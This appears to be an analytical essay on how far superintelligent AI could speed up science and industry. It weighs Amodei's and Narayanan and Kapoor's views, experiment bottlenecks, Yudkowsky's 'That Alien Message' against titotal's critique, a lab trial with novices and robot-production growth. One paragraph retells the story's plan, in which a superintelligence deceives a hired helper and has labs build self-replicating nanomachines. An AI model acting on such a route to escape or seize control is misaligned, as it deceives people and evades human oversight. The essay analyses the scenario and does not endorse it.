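|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | cells and animals grow at their own pace |
| Need for data | physicists have many theories of particles but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead |
| Constraints from people | clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits |
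| Physical laws | a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre |

Amodei expects a very intelligent system to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing an experiment on cells to replace one on live animals. He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one.

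Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect slower change. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building a product with it, and getting people to use the product well. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines. Building the product can also be slow. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, mastered chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades, because engineers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the last version had proved itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people,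 and that societies won't and shouldn't let AI developers scale these up rapidly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is mainly about how soon AI changes the economy. A machine could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence before hospitals had decided whether to buy it. Their case also applies less to an organisation that owns both the machine and a laboratory, since that organisation doesn't have to persuade anyone else to change. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI systems can't remove external bottlenecks by improving their own design. They acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

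### When waiting sets the pace

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let w be the share of a project that people spend waiting for physical processes, and suppose a machine does all the rest s times faster. The project as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Under Amdahl's law in computer engineering, the parts of a task that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole task can get. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 70 spent thinking and 30 waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in about 12 hours, but the cells still need 30 weeks. The project takes 30.07 weeks, which is about 3.33 times faster. With a machine that thinks only a hundred times faster, the project would still be about 3.26 times faster.

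| Share spent waiting | Gain from thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 30% | 3.3 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 2% | 48 times |
| none | 1,000 times |

The formula also makes it possible to compare people's guesses. Amodei's tenfold gain for biology fits a waiting share of about 10%. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but whose computers did not, and guessed that they might make progress 50 times faster. That fits a waiting share of just under 2%. His 50-fold guess is so high partly because he expected the researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, whereas the formula holds the list of experiments fixed.

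Mathematics is close to the bottom row. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did not have to wait for any experiment. A study of whether a drug lengthens human life is close to the other extreme, because researchers have to wait for the participants to live out their lives. The speedup from a superintelligence would therefore vary too much between fields to be expressed as a single number for all of science.

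### Fewer, parallel and simulated experiments

One reply is that a better thinker would change the plan. Suppose the 30 weeks of waiting in the example come from six five-week experiments run one after another.

| Plan | Waiting | Whole project | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, slow thinking | 30 weeks | 100 weeks | none |
| Same experiments, thinking 1,000 times faster | 30 weeks | 30.07 weeks | 3.3 times |
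| Only three of the six experiments | 15 weeks | 15.07 weeks | 6.6 times |
| Two of those three at the same time | 10 weeks | 10.07 weeks | 9.9 times |
| A simulation instead of one five-week round | 5 weeks | 5.07 weeks | 19.7 times |

Each change in the plan helps more than any further increase in speed could. But the plan still includes one five-week round, which limits the gain to 20 times.

How far a researcher can cut or combine experiments depends on the problem. Suppose one of 64 doses of a drug is the lowest that kills a certain kind of cell, and each test takes three days. Testing the middle dose of those remaining halves the possibilities each time, so a researcher can find the answer with six tests in 18 days. With more tests, a pipetting robot could finish in three days, since a standard laboratory plate has 96 small wells and the robot could test 63 doses at once. A compromise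 is to test seven doses that divide the range into eight parts, then seven more within the right part, which takes 14 tests and six days.

Intelligence cannot reduce the number of tests as freely. If all 64 doses are equally likely, at least six yes-or-no tests are needed, because each answer can at best halve the possibilities. A better chemist might know from the drug's structure that only eight doses are plausible, and would then need three tests, but that knowledge comes from earlier observations.

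Running tests in parallel also requires knowing in advance what to test. Amodei thinks experiments need some minimum number of rounds, because researchers can't deduce everything and have to learn from one round before designing the next. But he thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so many projects could run at once. His best example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that uses part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of that part since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. If so, they were missing an idea for much of that time. Hindsight makes this kind of example look stronger than it is, though, since nobody in the 1980s knew which of thousands of odd findings about bacteria would matter.

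Simulation is the most tempting way to avoid waiting for physical trials, but it works better for some tasks than others. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, compares walking with hammering. The robot company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, collecting what it called years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Simulated hammering is much harder to transfer to a real robot. When a robot walks, "the floor doesn't do anything", as a robotics executive quoted by Lee puts it, but a hammer twists and slips in the hand, and simulators handle such contact poorly.

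Lee extends this to office work. A model can practise programming and mathematics inside a computer, just as it can practise chess, but most professions involve clients, colleagues and rivals, whom nobody can simulate well. He therefore doubts that AI will disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028 as massively as many people expect. The argument is sound for skills that a model can learn only by practising the task itself, but weaker if skills carry over from other tasks, as they did when a general language model controlled a robot arm it had never used.

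A further difficulty for science is that a simulation contains only what its programmers knew or assumed. It can calculate the lift of a new wing from known laws, but it can't reveal a drug's unknown side effect on an organ that the model of the body leaves out. Sometimes a program can learn the missing regularities from existing measurements. AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins far better than decades of physical modelling had, but it learned from shapes that laboratories had already measured.

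A commenter in the discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei takes the bottlenecks too seriously. The commenter doesn't see how anyone could rule out a way round them if many times more intellectual effort went into the problem than civilisation has ever devoted to any topic. That is a reasonable warning against treating today's laboratory methods as permanent. But not knowing whether a limit is permanent isn't evidence that a way round it exists, and some biological processes may be impossible to speed up.

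### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the most extreme claim about how little observation a superintelligence would need. In it, stars brighten and dim, one each second, encoding pictures sent from another universe. The people of Earth, whose average IQ is 140, receive one picture every ten years and work out much of the physics of the senders' world from the first few. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple.

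To work out what the three frames measure, suppose the webcam takes 30 pictures a second, each pixel covers one millimetre, and someone drops the apple just as the camera takes the first picture.

| Frame | Time | Distance fallen | Fall since the last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | |
| Second | 1/30 s | 5.4 mm | 5.4 mm |
| Third | 2/30 s | 21.8 mm | 16.3 mm |

The apple falls 10.9 mm further in the second interval than in the first, and dividing that by the square of 1/30 of a second gives the familiar acceleration of 9.8 metres per second per second. If each position could be wrong by half a pixel, the true figure might be anywhere from about 8.0 to 11.6, though careful analysis of the image could narrow that range. Without information about the camera, a machine can calculate the acceleration only as about 11 pixels per frame per frame. It also needs a fourth frame to check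 whether the acceleration is constant, because some curve with constant acceleration passes through any three positions.

For a fall near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by a fraction of roughly gR/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the Earth's radius and c is the speed of light. That is 9.8 × 6,400,000 / (300,000,000)², or about 7 parts in ten billion. Over a fall of 21.8 mm, the difference is about 0.015 millionths of a millimetre, which is smaller than an atom and about one 66-millionth of a pixel. Even a perfect camera couldn't distinguish this from the effect of a very slightly different value of g. The part that depends on the apple's speed would be more than ten thousand times smaller than a proton.

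titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, argues that three frames wouldn't even lead a superintelligence to Newton's law that masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side fall straight down and don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against attraction. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is under three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds with no other force acting, each would move about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller, because of a slip in the arithmetic.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the eighteenth century, he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

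There are also simpler explanations for the fall, such as the ground pulling on everything equally or the camera being in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 10^25 times heavier than anything in it. titotal reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with programs that contain neither Newton's law nor Einstein's. A machine that deduced general relativity from these pictures would therefore be wrong about the world they show.

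### Forming a theory and confirming it

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the machine would be considering general relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. But titotal took this to mean that the machine would think general relativity fairly likely, a claim that is much harder to defend.

Evidence favours one theory over another only to the extent that the two give it different probabilities. The rule that everything accelerates downwards at the same rate, Newton's theory and Einstein's all predict the same three frames to within a pixel, so the frames don't change the odds between them. Yudkowsky measures a machine's performance against an ideal reasoner that, like AIXI, starts by giving shorter programs more weight. If Newton's theory plus a description of the unseen Earth takes 100 bits more than the simple rule, it starts about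 10^30 times less likely, and the frames don't change that ratio. General relativity would be one of an enormous number of theories that fit the frames equally well. A machine with unlimited computing power could keep track of them all, but an engineer who had to act on one of them would have no reason to pick Einstein's.

One of titotal's examples nevertheless supports Yudkowsky. Einstein's path to general relativity began with the idea that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from the acceleration of the room. This is the spaceship explanation, and falling objects suggest it because they all fall with the same acceleration. An excellent mathematician could conceivably get from there to Einstein's equations, as Einstein did, but he also had Newton's theory, Riemann's geometry and a theory of light based on a century of experiments.

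According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence. The system could check its theory without new observations. By 1911 astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds (a hundredth of a degree) a century, and general relativity accounts for the difference. The other early test, the bending of starlight by the Sun, required new observations, which astronomers made by photographing an eclipse in 1919.

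A machine that passed Hassabis's test would show that it could find a deep theory in evidence others had collected, but not that it could have done so without the astronomers who tracked Mercury. Failure would be harder to interpret, because there is far less text from before 1911 than current models learn from. The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier, since Einstein published a first version of his light-bending prediction that year, with half the correct value.

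Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are good at generalising from examples and increasingly good at proof, but lack the mechanism for inventing explanations that the test requires. The paper's example is general relativity, where observations were too scarce for finding patterns in data to have been enough. AI's later successes in mathematics, such as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, are evidence that models can produce new ideas. They don't settle whether models can explain nature, because a physical idea, unlike a mathematical one, can be confirmed only by observation.

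As titotal concedes, any machine that people are likely to build will know more than one that has only webcam images of an apple. A machine that has read a physics textbook doesn't need to work out physics from the apple. The dispute matters for questions that no existing data can answer. For example, a machine that knew every published result about a disease still couldn't tell which of two untested drugs works if everything doctors have seen so far is consistent with either one working.

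### Novices at the laboratory bench

Knowledge that people already have can also be hard to put into practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help beginners with laboratory work. The study randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both had the internet, and one also had the best language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

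| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. With only nine completions, the data are compatible with anything from a quarter of the control group's success rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with language models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the true effect could be nil.

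Part of the trouble was that the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials in the DNA assembly task, so their users ordered sooner but not more accurately. A better model would fix that. Another part seems to lie in the work itself, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any language model. Video can show how someone holds a pipette, which is hard to convey in text. It is unclear how much better the participants would have done with perfect advice.

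The trial therefore gives little support to a general limit on what intelligence can do in a laboratory, since the participants were beginners and the models are now well over a year old. It is good evidence for the narrower point that doing well on biology tests, as these models did, doesn't guarantee success in laboratory work.

### Acting through people and networks

A machine directing laboratory work would have little reason to rely on beginners. Amodei's "powerful AI" has no body, but it can do whatever a person can do from a computer, including ordering materials, directing experiments, controlling robots and laboratory equipment, and giving people instructions. He compares it to the head of a laboratory, who may leave all the experiments to graduate students. The program in Ma and Narayanan's example worked in the same way on a smaller scale, earning money online with a person's clerical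 help.

*That Alien Message* ends with a darker version. The people of Earth turn out to live in a simulation run by the senders, and they think far faster than the senders do. They get access to the senders' internet, send designs to laboratories that make the equivalent of proteins, and pay an unsuspecting person to mix the contents of some vials. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones. The whole plan takes three of the senders' days. A machine could plausibly hire a laboratory and deceive a helper, because people do both. The story is less persuasive in assuming that the design would work without repeated trials, which Amodei doubts.

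The most obvious drawback of working through people is delay. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could do about six weeks' worth of human thinking while a technician works for an hour. People may also misunderstand an order, refuse it or report it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their prediction has not yet had a fair test. AI did beat professional canvassers in the experiment on raising donations, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity of their own accord. Whether they are right may not matter much in practice, because people do most laboratory and factory work for wages and need no unusual persuasion.

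Relying on hired workers limits the scale of what a machine could do, because there are only so many skilled technicians and they have other employers. To do much more physical work than people can supply, a machine would need robots, which people or other machines would have to build.

### How fast robots could multiply

*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Forethought, estimates how quickly physical production could grow once AI can do all intellectual work. It describes three stages. In the first, people still do the manual work but AI directs it. More productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones would double it again. Together these would multiply output by about 12, which the analysis rounds to a tenfold increase within a few years.

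In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and build more robots. Forethought thinks such factories could double in number about once a year using current physical technology. The last and most speculative stage is manufacturing with very small machines that can build almost any structure. Forethought expects all of this to lag behind progress in AI itself. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least every year, while robot technology may take up to four years to double in efficiency. It also takes longer to build a robot than to copy a program.

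AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure with a different method. It uses the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. Physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

Present growth is much slower. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that annual production doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely between types of robot. The parts in shortest supply for humanoid robots are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Existing suppliers could make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year,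 some 30 times current output. At 500,000 a year, building ten million would take 20 years. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise this limit in response to demand, but they will need to build new factories first.

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. They take 60 years if each doubling takes six years, and ten years if each takes one. Which figure applies depends mostly on whether robots can do the work of making robots, and in late 2026 they still fail at many simpler jobs. Forethought's first stage doesn't need capable robots. Its largest single factor is a threefold gain from running firms better, and the stage requires firms to reorganise around a machine's advice. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that reorganisation to take decades, as it did with electric power. A company set up from the start to follow the machine's directions wouldn't have to reorganise, but it would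 still have to wait for parts such as gears.
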